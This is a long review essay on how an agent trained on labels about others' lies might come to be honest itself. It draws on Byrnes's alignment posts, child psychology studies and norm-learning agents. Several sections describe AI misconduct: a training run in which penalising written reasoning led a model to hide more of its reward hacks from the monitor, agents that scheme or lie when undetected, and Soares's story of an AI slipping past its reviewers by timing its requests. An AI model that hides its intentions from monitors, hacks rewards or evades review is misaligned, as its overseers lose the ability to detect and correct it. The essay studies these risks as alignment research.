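Byrnes accepted part of Shah's criticism and rewrote the post to grant that AI assistants might keep an agent from drifting far towards scheming. Byrnes answered the rest with an analogy to a child who gets a thrill from climbing and sincerely says they would like to go to outer space. A parent can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but to prevent the wish, the parent would have to stop the child from ever climbing a tree or play structure. Byrnes thinks that an agent needs only a few rewarded violations, perhaps trivial ones, to start wishing for big ones. That may be true of children, but the analogy does not show how many climbs it takes to produce the wish.

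Shah also objected that training rewards actions over a limited period, so the agent should seek power only if doing so increases its reward within that period. In 2025 the period was short, and Shah thought Byrnes should conclude that scheming might happen, not that the approach was doomed. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or more, because the most valuable tasks depend on long memory. Byrnes denied that the period limits planning at all in a brain-like agent, and gave the example of a ten-year-old son with a thirty-year career plan.

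*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that training might instead turn a schemer into an agent that wants the reward itself. A schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while that serves my long-term goal". Training never requires the second half of this reasoning, so that half might gradually disappear. The resulting agent would be less inclined to wait years for its chance, but it would still lie whenever a lie scored better.

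Redwood Research's second proposal, *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, assumes that some violations will go undetected. It would give a model a fairly harmless motive, such as wanting a high score on the current task, before reinforcement begins. The 15 missed lies would then strengthen that motive instead of a more dangerous one. After training, users could satisfy it by truthfully telling the model that it will get full marks whatever it does.

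Byrnes exempts most language models to date from the argument, because reinforcement from human feedback has added little to the abilities they got from text, and developers limit how far the rewards can change the models. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* credits the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen examples. But developers now also reinforce models on tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests, and Byrnes notes that these models have often lied and cheated. As models get more of this training, it further dilutes the good behaviour they absorbed from text.

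### Penalising thoughts

If the problem is that rewards depend on what the overseer can see the agent do, an obvious remedy is to base them on what the agent thinks. Lies begin with an intention to mislead whether or not they are caught, so the rewards could rely on a detector of that intention. This might be a probe, a simple classifier that detects dishonesty from the model's internal activity, or a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

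Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* why the reward has to respond to thoughts. Suppose an innate reward function penalises the sight of a big spider. The fear will at first spread to the thought of a spider somewhere behind you, because the two are similar. But if no penalty ever follows the thought alone, the learning algorithm will learn to tell them apart and the fear of the unseen spider will fade, so you could stop being afraid by closing your eyes. The fear lasts only if the thought itself triggers a penalty. By the same reasoning, an aversion to lying will fade for undetected lies unless the intention to lie is also penalised. Byrnes believes that human moral feelings rest on rewards of this kind, including Approval Reward, a proposed innate response to what people we esteem seem to think of us.

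*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental version of this at Google, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run as small and not part of any production model. The 61% is a fall in the frequency of words related to hacking, not in the number of hacks, and features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. If we treat that as a 26% rise in hacks, which is only a rough guide, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about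 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

The penalty did more to stop the model writing about shortcuts than to stop it taking them. Training had again confused being dishonest with being caught, this time in the model's reasoning. OpenAI had found something similar in *CoT Monitoring*. Adding the monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved under light optimisation, but under heavier optimisation they hid their intentions and kept hacking. Google cites its own result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

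A detector that reads a model's written reasoning is easy to fool because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does. A detector that read internal activity would be harder to fool, but one commenter on Byrnes's post argued that the problem is the same in principle, because any imperfect detector rewards "follow the rules unless you can fool the detector". Byrnes partly agreed, noting that some rewards for thoughts don't help. Curiosity, for example, rewards an agent for what it learns rather than what it does, and makes the problem harder. Byrnes's case for better rewards of this kind rests mostly on the fact that many people stay honest when nobody is looking, but Byrnes admitted that a full explanation of why they do was still missing.

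### Deceiving without a deceptive thought

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that even a detector that recognised every deceptive thought might not be enough, a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. He illustrates it with an admittedly fanciful story. An AI is designing a microscopic machine and sends instructions to a human-run laboratory. Training has given the AI an internal detector that suppresses deceptive thoughts as they begin. Long instructions cause long delays because the operators stop to review them. The AI can't think about the review, since that would be a first step towards avoiding it. It notices only that its reasoning about the delays keeps stalling, and treats this as a fault to repair.

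So the AI uses a method that has worked on other problems. It restates the situation as an abstract network of points and links and searches for a path to the goal. The path it finds is to wait for a certain weekday, send about a dozen small requests, and then send the long one. This gives the AI a way past its reviewers, and it never had a thought that the detector could recognise.

Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would serve the AI's goal, and that a good general reasoner can discover a useful fact in many ways. Training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts barely reduces its ability, but training it not to combine its methods in new ways would severely impair it. Soares suggests that developers could either build an AI whose goals deception would not serve, or understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods start to combine in a deceptive direction.

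Byrnes answered in the comments that the AI in the story was doomed from the start, because it put all its intelligence into the machine and none into being honest. An AI that also actively wanted to be honest would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead someone, and would count finding and fixing one as a success. When its reasoning about the delays stalled, it would have a motive to ask whether the detector was right.

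Another commenter doubted that training would produce such a wish, arguing that "build this machine" is a concrete goal, whereas "don't deceive" forbids a large and ill-defined class of behaviour. Penalties for deception might therefore produce only a set of reflexive aversions, which the AI would treat as obstacles on reflection. Byrnes saw no built-in advantage for the wish to build the machine, since each wish gets in the way of the other. An agent that values log *A* + log *B*, where *A* is progress on the machine and *B* is honesty, has no reason to rid itself of either wish. If it divides one unit of effort between them, the total is greatest at half each, and giving up honesty entirely would bring the total to minus infinity.

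The formula shows that such an agent is possible but doesn't show that reinforcement would produce one. Byrnes conceded that penalties are probably worse than rewards at creating a wish the agent endorses, because an agent that finds deception unpleasant also finds it unpleasant to wonder whether a plan is deceptive, and so avoids the question. Rewarding honest conduct would help with that, though an overseer who misses 15 lies will reward those too. Byrnes called penalising deception a really bad plan, partly because it also punishes getting caught, and did not know how to produce the positive wish reliably.

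### Rejecting plans on which the assessors disagree

Byrnes uses "conservatism" to mean holding back when motives conflict. The agent rejects any plan that receives conflicting assessments from its thought assessors. A monitor could also detect other signs of trouble, such as a very uncertain score from one assessor, or a plan that seems alternately good and bad as the agent attends to different parts of it. On detecting any such sign, the monitor would force the plan's score below zero. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, the agent Byrnes imagines should dislike both options and keep looking for a way to stop the trolley.

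Conservatism could settle the tie in the worked example if the overseer catches all 60 lies. Suppose the agent has one assessor for each rule. The two disagree only about lies that nobody would detect, so a conservative agent rejects those and stays honest. But if the overseer misses 15 lies, training on the labels makes the honesty assessor more likely to approve of undetectable lies too. After enough training the two assessors agree, and the monitor has no disagreement to detect. Rejecting disputed plans therefore helps when the labels fit both rules, but not when the labels are wrong.

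Requiring every assessor's approval can paralyse the agent. Suppose each assessor wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans, independently of the others. About 74% of harmless plans would get through with six assessors, but only about 8% with fifty. Original plans would probably fare worse, since they resemble the training examples least. Byrnes similarly objects that penalising an agent for anything unfamiliar would also prevent new ideas.

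One commenter proposed a penalty that the agent could reduce by learning more. The agent would subtract five standard deviations from its estimate of a plan's value. A plan worth 10 with a standard deviation of 3 would score −5, and lose to a plan worth 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would score 1.5. But the agent could run a small, safe experiment to reduce its uncertainty and then reconsider the first plan, so caution wouldn't have to stop it from acting. The method depends on the agent being uncertain about the plans that might be bad, though, and an agent that has got away with many lies may be confident that lying again will work.

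Asking a person is another way out of paralysis. Byrnes considered having the monitor shut the agent down and print its internal activity, so that programmers could work out what it was thinking and score the plan themselves. He doubted that interpretability tools would be good enough for this. An agent that wanted to ask could explain the difficulty in its own words, but that desire would come from the same training as its other motives and could go wrong in the same way. For example, the agent might ask a leading question, or ask a supervisor who was drunk.

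## How people apply to themselves what they learn from watching others

Most people who never shoplift learned not to by seeing what others thought of thieves, rather than by getting caught. They came to regard theft as something they don't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes how people tend, from an early age, to identify, adopt and enforce their community's norms. So people solve the first-person problem at least some of the time, and Byrnes has studied how they do it, looking for a method that an artificial agent might use.

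Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* defines having a norm through three kinds of behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary. A child may enforce a norm and comment on it without complying, for example by scolding a brother who doesn't share and saying that everyone should, while keeping all the sweets. The first-person problem is mainly about compliance, but much of the evidence on young children concerns enforcement and commentary.

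### Children who saw someone else punished

In *Influence of Models' Reinforcement Contingencies on the Acquisition of Imitative Responses* (1965), the psychologist Albert Bandura tested whether a consequence for one person changes what another person does. Sixty-six nursery-school children watched a film of an adult attacking a large inflatable doll in unusual ways, such as hitting it with a mallet. Each child saw one of three endings. Either a second adult praised the attacker as a "strong champion" (according to a textbook chapter from Texas Wesleyan University), a second adult scolded and spanked the attacker, or the attack had no consequence.

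Each child was then left alone with the doll, without instructions. Children who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the attacks than the other two groups. Praise made little difference compared with no consequence. An experimenter then offered every child a treat for showing what the adult in the film had done, and the difference between the groups disappeared. According to *Albert Bandura*, a course text from the University of Texas at El Paso, the children who saw the punishment had learned as many aggressive acts as either of the other groups. A chart that the textbook publisher Macmillan adapted from the paper also supports the conclusion that the children had learned more than they first showed.

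The punishment in the film was a third-person label, and it changed what the children themselves did, although nobody had ever punished them for hitting this doll. But they seem to have learned something closer to "people get punished for this" than to "this is wrong", because a treat was enough to make them attack the doll again. They resemble the agent that avoids only the lies its overseer can catch. The experiment doesn't fully separate these two lessons, though, because hitting an inflatable doll harms nobody, and a child may reasonably take an adult's request for a demonstration as permission.

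### Children who correct a puppet

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, looked for a response closer to "this is wrong" by letting children watch someone make a mistake. In their first study, an experimenter showed made-up games to each of 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from German daycare centres. In one game, called daxing, the player pushes a building block across a board with a bat until it falls into a gutter. The experimenter also tipped the board so that the block slid in, and treated this as an accident. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet called Max said he was going to dax, then tipped the board.

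In the control condition, the experimenter presented pushing and tipping as equally good options, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something. He then tipped the board exactly as before. A child who simply disliked tipping would object in both conditions. Each child did two tasks in each condition, and observers counted protests phrased as rules ("It does not go like this!") separately from plain commands ("Take the stick!").

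The three-year-olds used the language of rules more often when Max was making a mistake, *t*(23) = 3.32, *p* < .01. The two-year-olds showed no reliable difference in this (*p* = .26), but both ages protested more at mistakes when commands were also counted. In a second study, with 24 three-year-olds, every child learned the game and only Max's announcement varied. He said either that he would dax or that he would rather build, then built with the blocks. The children protested far more when he had said he would dax. The difference between conditions explained 70% of the variation in protests, leaving aside stable differences between children. For 24 two-year-olds with a simpler game, the figure was 23%, and these children hardly used the language of rules.

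After one adult's demonstration and a few turns of their own, the three-year-olds took the rule to cover anyone who joined the game. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) review later studies that used the same method and found a similar grasp of the unspoken rules of pretend play. They call this understanding agent-neutral, meaning that children take the norm to hold for everybody. This is weaker than an impersonal rule in Nagel's sense, because a child can think everyone should dax properly without wanting to minimise the number of daxing mistakes in the world.

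Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, ask what children's protests can show about how they understand norms. In the second study, Max says one thing and does another, so a child might be objecting to the mismatch. Silence is also hard to interpret. Children who protested little at Max's mistakes had also tended not to step in when he made simple practical errors during the warm-up (*r* = .46), and some of them may just have been shy.

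The children learned the rule through their own play and then applied it to the puppet Max, which is also the less useful direction for Byrnes's purposes. Rakoczy and colleagues did not measure whether a child who corrected Max would keep to the rule when breaking it was more fun.

### Knowing the rule and favouring oneself

In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Smith, Blake and Harris compared what children say about sharing with what they do. Children aged three to eight had stickers they could share with another child. At every age, they said that they and other children should share equally. But only the seven- and eight-year-olds did so, while the younger ones kept more for themselves.

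Scores on a test of self-control did not account for the change with age. In a second study, children aged three to six correctly predicted that they would favour themselves. If their willpower had failed only at the last moment, they should have predicted that they would share. Smith, Blake and Harris concluded that young children know the norm but give it little weight when following it means giving something up.

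These children applied the rule to themselves, which learning from videos of Alice does not guarantee, but they still did not act on it. An artificial agent could likewise correctly classify its own plan as deception and carry it out anyway, if it gives that classification little weight relative to the plan's benefits.

Adults can judge their own actions more leniently than they judge the same actions by others. In *Moral Hypocrisy* (2007), Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno had participants divide two tasks, one quick and easy and the other long and tedious, between themselves and a stranger. Participants could let a computer assign the tasks at random, but most gave themselves the easy one. They rated this choice as fairer than other participants did after watching someone else make it. People were about as lenient towards members of their own group as towards themselves, even though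 the experimenters had created the groups minutes earlier on a trivial basis.

Valdesolo and DeSteno found this leniency again in *The Duality of Virtue* (2008), where they also had some participants hold a string of digits in memory while giving their ratings. Those participants judged themselves as harshly as they judged others. Valdesolo and DeSteno inferred that people first react to unfairness in the same way whoever commits it, then reason their way to an excuse for themselves if they have attention to spare. If so, people do apply to themselves the labels they apply to others, and deliberation partly undoes this. The evidence is weak on its own because it comes from a single laboratory game run by one research group. Researchers have looked for the same leniency in language models, where they call it self-attribution bias.

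### How "she dislikes liars" might become "I don't want to lie"

Byrnes's explanation starts with a three-year-old who sees a seven-year-old do something and wants to do it too. The younger child wants to because they look up to the older one, not because the older one offered a reward or an instruction. Byrnes suspects that moral norms spread through the same admiration.

The puzzle is how the brain's inborn reward circuits could react when an unlabelled pattern in the world model happens to mean "my cousin is disgusted with me". Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Take a small girl, Nora, who admires her older cousin, Zoe:

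1. Innate detectors in Nora's brain respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and switch on a signal that another person is there. With learning, merely thinking of Zoe comes to switch it on too.
2. While the signal is on, Nora's brain briefly stops attending to her own bodily feelings. If the thought of Zoe calls up a feeling at that moment, the reward circuits treat it as Zoe's feeling.
3. If Nora regards Zoe as a friend, Zoe's pleasure gives Nora a positive reward and Zoe's displeasure a negative one. For an enemy, the signs are reversed. The more important Zoe seems to Nora, the larger the reward.
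4. The signal is strongest when Zoe looks at Nora or calls out to her. At such moments Zoe is usually thinking about Nora, so Nora becomes especially sensitive to how Zoe feels about *her*.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses the term "Sympathy Reward" for the reward Nora gets from Zoe's feelings in general. "Approval Reward" comes from the same circuit, in the special case where Zoe is thinking about Nora.

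Suppose Nora hears Zoe sneer at a boy who lied. Nora's world model now contains the fact that Zoe dislikes liars. A week later Nora breaks a cup and thinks of blaming the dog. She imagines Zoe being disgusted with her. The imagined disgust gives Nora a negative reward before she has told any lie. Her brain then lowers the value of the thoughts she was having, which include "I am lying".

In the toy example, the penalty arrives while *M*, the feature for the agent's own deception, is active. Nora has used her imagination to turn Zoe's sneer from a third-person label into a first-person one. Byrnes thinks people imagine how those they admire see them perhaps 10,000 times a day. Pride is the pleasant version of this habit. After enough repetitions, Nora would find the idea of being a liar unpleasant without having to think of Zoe explicitly.

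Nora learns something like a rule about her own conduct, because the disgust she imagines is directed at her. She would probably also come to like condemning other people who lie, since Zoe would approve of that. One commenter doubted that Approval Reward could create this liking, because condemning liars earns approval only where people already see it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that anger already has ordinary causes, as when two sisters want different dinners. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about what they dislike, so Nora can show Zoe that she dislikes lying by getting angry at a liar. A liking for condemning others is undesirable if a designer wants an agent to be strict with itself but relaxed about bystanders.

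The theory also allows for excuses. The penalty falls on a thought, so Nora can escape it by thinking something else. *Social drives 1* lists ways people avoid the discomfort of another person's suffering. They look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, treat them as an enemy, decide they don't matter, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes believes people avoid disapproval in the same ways, and sometimes find new friends instead of changing their habits. This account fits the finding that people judge themselves more strictly when they are too busy to make excuses, though other theories of self-justification would fit it equally well.

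This account is a hypothesis. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and how they generalise, but calls the specific social instincts much more speculative, and oversimplified at best. Nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons that the theory requires. Byrnes also raises an apparent difficulty. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other, but in his experience they often don't. He answers that the balance depends on when the circuit fires, so someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to overheard voices will mostly learn to want approval. That may be right, but an explanation this flexible is hard to test against how people vary.

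*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* supports part of this idea. It argues that from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed norms on by acting as reinforcement and punishment. Byrnes mainly adds that imagined approval does this too, which matters most for conduct that nobody sees.

### The sense of should

There are many other competing theories of how people acquire and follow norms. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list explanations based on reinforcement learning, shared intentions, inborn mechanisms specific to norms, and the reduction of prediction errors in the brain. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) develop the prediction-error explanation in *The sense of should*, and their account does not require a reward for approval.

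One account of why people follow others' expectations starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Some of that energy goes to learning from failed predictions, many of which are about other people. If I do what you expect, you will probably keep behaving in ways I can predict, but otherwise your next move is harder to foresee and my brain has to work to catch up. On this view, people learn to feel anxious before they violate an expectation. This anxiety is the "sense of should", and it is why someone suppresses a cough in a quiet hallway even though nobody would punish them for coughing.

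Theriault and colleagues, following Adam Smith, argue that concern for reputation can't fully explain why people follow norms, since someone who cared only about reputation would want only to *appear* to follow them. They add that people who flout norms are often popular. They also distinguish the sense of should from moral obligation, which they think comes from a person's own values and may conflict with what others expect, as when someone tells a painful truth. Their theory therefore covers a good deal of everyday conformity but not much of the honesty that Byrnes wants to explain. In *Our brains use morality to save energy*, Theriault-Brown later extends the idea to moral feelings, which on this view make people's behaviour predictable to themselves as well as to others.

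The two theories make different predictions about a person whom everyone expects to lie, such as a notorious bluffer. The sense of should would push the bluffer towards lying again, while Approval Reward would do so only if the people the bluffer admires enjoy the bluffing. An artificial agent with only a sense of should would be honest if its supervisors expected it to be, but would feel some pressure to cheat if they expected that instead.

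Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, call the motive to conform intrinsically fragile because it works by reducing uncertainty. It might fail because a person can also reduce uncertainty by avoiding company or by getting better at predicting people. An agent that could predict its supervisors no matter what it did to them would have little reason to conform.

### Whether honesty needs a chance of being caught

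Approval Reward may be fragile for a similar reason. Byrnes argues both sides in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which considers what would happen if programmers gave a brain-like AI something like these human drives.

Byrnes's own experience of temptation gives a reason for pessimism. When he is about to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The image deters him only because getting caught is at least faintly plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a liar gains 1 from a lie and loses 100 if caught. The lie is then a bad bet whenever the chance of getting caught is above 1%, as it is for many human lies. For an agent clever enough to reduce that chance to one in a million, the expected loss is only 0.0001. Norms that hold among people of roughly equal power might therefore collapse between a superintelligent agent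 and its makers. Worse, an agent that treated admiration as an outcome to achieve could brainwash people into admiring it.

On the optimistic side, people care what others would think of them even when those others can never find out. Some are moved by what Jesus or a cartoon character would think, and people don't try to manipulate a cartoon character's opinion. Byrnes finds that fear of exposure doesn't explain his own behavior well either. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but annoying people in public hardly bothers him as long as he is sure he's right. He seems to be protecting a picture of himself as honest and correct. If each lie does 5 units of damage to that picture, whether or not anyone finds out, then a lie that gains him 1 unit leaves him worse off however small the chance of exposure.

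The pessimist can reply that the picture needs to be maintained. People who live without social contact, or with unchecked power over others, often become unreasonable or behave badly, perhaps because pride fades without occasional real praise and real shame. Byrnes gives a partial counterexample in Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble, but Lee never had absolute power, and one leader is not much evidence. Byrnes also grants elsewhere that when someone is sure of getting away with something, a friend's likely disapproval may have very little influence, and only because the situation resembles earlier ones in which they were caught. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, where knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't remove the anxiety immediately, though it may well do so after a year of sitting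 there.

Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

In Byrnes's example, a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur in either of two ways. On the person-first route, people Bob admires think that knowing about wine is impressive, so he takes it up and feels proud of it. On the desire-first route, Bob starts out loving wine, comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then sees himself as the sort of person he admires.

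Nora learned her honesty by the person-first route. Programmers could try this with an artificial agent, and would have an advantage over parents, because they could choose whose approval the agent wants. But if they chose a supervisor called Hugh, they still couldn't choose what the agent learns about pleasing him. Hugh may approve of honest work on some days and of flattery on others, and these occasions share only his expression of approval. Byrnes also expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than "being honest", because how the agent comes across affects what Hugh does next. The agent would therefore probably come to want status and would lie to get it.

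Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. The agent would have an inborn dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives alone offer no protection, since understanding the world is useful for almost any goal. But such an agent might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in being one of them. A second process could help, in which the agent's own excitement influences its sense of what others feel. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game, and beams afterwards even though the adult has told him twice that they don't care. An agent like that would want to share what it had found out, even if its audience hadn't asked.

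The weak point is the step from wanting to know the truth to wanting to tell it, since spies and card players care a great deal about the truth and still deceive people. Byrnes's main evidence is himself and like-minded colleagues, and he admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar. He also admits that no engineer starting from scratch would design anything so convoluted, and that he is hazy about some of the details. Approval would still have a part in the design, because the agent has to share its insights with real people. So would Sympathy Reward, which on its own would lead a powerful agent to maximise pleasant feelings, in the extreme case by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Byrnes expects pride and respect for other people's wishes to restrain this if the programmers balance the rewards correctly, but he does not know what the right balance is.

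### When the labels should stop

Whatever method first teaches an agent to feel that lying is bad, its programmers have to decide how long to keep training that feeling with labels. Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma. If the training never stops, the agent will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. If the training stops, the agent's reactions gradually become outdated, like the frozen thought assessors.

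People face the dilemma too, and they mostly keep updating. Someone who joins a firm where everybody pads their expenses may find after a few years that padding no longer feels like stealing. Byrnes used to alternate between rejecting plans because of the first danger and rejecting them because of the second. In 2026 he tentatively concluded that, if we must choose, we should mostly accept continued updating, since humanity already lives with it.

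Delay and foresight might make this safer in an artificial agent. Byrnes's favoured plan is for the agent to spend its early life thinking about the risks of AI and discussing them with people, which would postpone some of the strange new technologies that might break its values. However, hard thinking about philosophy can change an agent's concepts even without new technology. A single capable agent could also notice that its standards were slipping and take steps to preserve them, whereas human cultures drift with nobody in charge. But the agent would have a reason to do this only if it already cared about being honest.

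## Artificial agents that learn norms from others' conduct

Several research groups have built agents whose norms come partly from data about other actors. They weren't trying to solve Byrnes's problem, but each needed a way to make labels on others' conduct affect the agent's own choices. In most cases, a designer made that connection by hand.

### An agent that learns from public punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies sixteen agents in a simulated field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone eats better if the group plants a single colour. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents disagree about which colour to plant, since half get double reward from red berries and half from green. Each agent takes on the colour of the berry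 it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free rider.

The agents can zap each other with a short-range beam. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark lasts takes 10 points from the target, as many as an agent gains from five to ten berries.

The zaps supply the labels. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the system records what the first agent sees and whether it fires. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Every agent receives all these records and trains its own classifier on them, to predict from a single image whether the group would disapprove. The classifier then determines an extra reward:

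- +α if the agent zaps someone and the classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more
- −β if the agent zaps someone and the classifier puts it below 0.5
- 0 if the agent doesn't zap anyone

In the berry game, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, so a zap the group would endorse was worth a fifth of an ordinary berry.

Over 20 runs, groups with the extra reward came closer to planting a single colour than groups without it, and earned more in total even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The same happened in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Zapping did not become less common in either game, so the gain must have come from a change in how the agents used it. Some groups settled on a bad norm, planting blue berries, which no agent prefers, apparently because of chance patterns early in training.

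The reward formula suggests that the agents' compliance did not come from applying the labels on others to themselves, because the extra reward depends only on zapping. An agent that eats instead of planting loses no reward from its own classifier, however confidently its classifier predicts that the group punishes free riders. It learns to plant because other agents zap it when it doesn't. So these agents learn to enforce the norm by watching others, and to comply with it by being punished. Byrnes wants nearly the reverse, an agent that is strict with itself and leaves bystanders alone.

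The agent receives its classifier's output when it chooses an action, so the output could inform its planting as well as its zapping. But the output gives it no reason to plant if nobody is going to zap it. One could test this by disabling the beams after training and letting the agents keep learning. The formula implies that they would then plant only to the extent that planting itself brought reward.

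The training events are not all third-person, because the public record covers every pair of agents and so includes the zaps the learner itself received. These would be about one in sixteen if zaps were spread evenly. However, the stored image shows what the punisher saw, and in it the learner is a coloured figure like any other. The learner is like Perry looking at the man in the mirror. A designer could run the classifier on an outside view of the learner and subtract points whenever it predicted a zap. That would transfer the labels to the learner's own conduct, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not include such a penalty.

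They also had to stop training the classifier partway through. In the pollution game, when it kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that agents still zapped some cooperators at random, and the classifier learned to recommend this. Another is that once agents stopped offending, the classifier had no new offences to learn from and lost the ability to recognise them. Any agent that learns norms from live punishments may have this second problem, because punishments become rare when others follow the norm. The classifier also needs a visible cue, such as the colour grey, and most lies have no such cue.

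### A classifier trained on a comic strip

*Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights* in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and labelled Gallant's sentences good and Goofus's bad. After fine-tuning on half of the sentences, the language model BERT classified 90.8% of the other half correctly, compared with 81.8% for human participants. With no further training, the model scored 74.1% on plot outlines from an old handbook for fiction writers and 65.0% on summaries of science fiction.

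Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used this classifier to steer agents in three small text games. The agent chooses from a list of commands such as "eat carrot". Crowdworkers had rewritten each command as a sentence about a person, such as "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The classifier gives this sentence one score for being acceptable, *N*, and another for being unacceptable, *B*. The researchers tried three ways of using the scores:

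- multiply the game's reward by *N*
- multiply the game's reward by *N* − *B*
- leave the reward alone, and multiply the agent's preference for each command by *N* − *B* before it chooses

The first two methods change the reward only at steps that earn one. An insult that earns nothing still earns nothing after multiplication, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. The third method applies at every step, but it can raise the preference for a command with a negative verdict. Preferences are raw scores that can be negative, so a preference of −2 multiplied by a verdict of −1 becomes +2.

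In one game, the agent is a superhero who can stop a bank robbery by beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or by asking politely and persuading the robbers to surrender. The violent route is shorter, and an agent without the classifier learned to take it. With either of the first two methods, the agent almost always took the peaceful route, and with the third it did so more than half the time. All the agents learned to complete the task. In another game, a post office clerk loses reward by stopping to help people. The agent almost never helped with either of the first two methods. With the third, it helped much more often but earned only about 40% of the best task score.

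The classifier performed worse on the games than on the comics. On average it scored "help teammates" 0.363 for acceptable and 0.200 for unacceptable, but it scored "annoy teammates" almost the same, at 0.345 and 0.218. It rated shooting robbers as more acceptable than unacceptable, and walking north as the reverse. When the researchers compared three sets of wordings for the superhero's commands, two led to mostly peaceful behaviour and one to mixed behaviour, so the agent's conduct depended partly on how a crowdworker had phrased its options.

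A later version of the corpus, *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025), adds the drawings and a second task, which is to identify the social principle that an action follows or violates. Both tasks concern the characters in the strip, and neither involves an agent choosing what to do.

### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, ran a much larger test on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. Students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and marking morally significant events with a severity from 1 to 3. The researchers used these marks to measure the agents' behaviour.

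The labels that steered the agents came from a separate dataset, ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. In its section on everyday morality, a narrator describes something they did ("I broke into a building"), and the label records whether it was clearly wrong. Crowdworkers wrote about 10,000 short examples, and 11,000 longer ones came from Reddit. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to predict the labels.

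During play, the program puts "I" in front of each command the agent is considering, so that "take money" becomes "I take money." RoBERTa scores the sentence for immorality, and the program adjusts the agent's estimate of the command's value:

Q′(*c*, *a*) = Q(*c*, *a*) − γ · 1[*f*(*a*) > τ]

Here Q is the value the agent has learned for action *a* in context *c*, and *f* is RoBERTa's score. The bracket equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, which is large enough to rule out almost any action that RoBERTa classifies as immoral.

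The total severity of the agent's immoral actions fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode. (The paper's text says 64%, but its averages don't support that.) Severity fell in 22 of the 25 games, and progress through the games hardly changed, at 3.64% compared with 3.68%. When the researchers replaced RoBERTa's predictions with the students' marks, severity fell to 0.13. Most of the harm that remained with RoBERTa therefore came from its mistakes rather than from how the agent used the labels. RoBERTa was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of moral questions.

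Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward after each immoral action instead of banning such actions beforehand. Severity was then 2.15 with RoBERTa's labels and 1.26 with the students' labels. So even with accurate labels on everything it did, an agent that learned from penalties did 40% of the original harm.

### Where the transfer happens

The "I" in these sentences does not solve the first-person problem, because in ETHICS "I" refers to thousands of anonymous narrators, none of whom is the agent. The comics classifier did a similar job with "he". The pronoun probably helps mainly by making the sentence resemble the classifier's training data.

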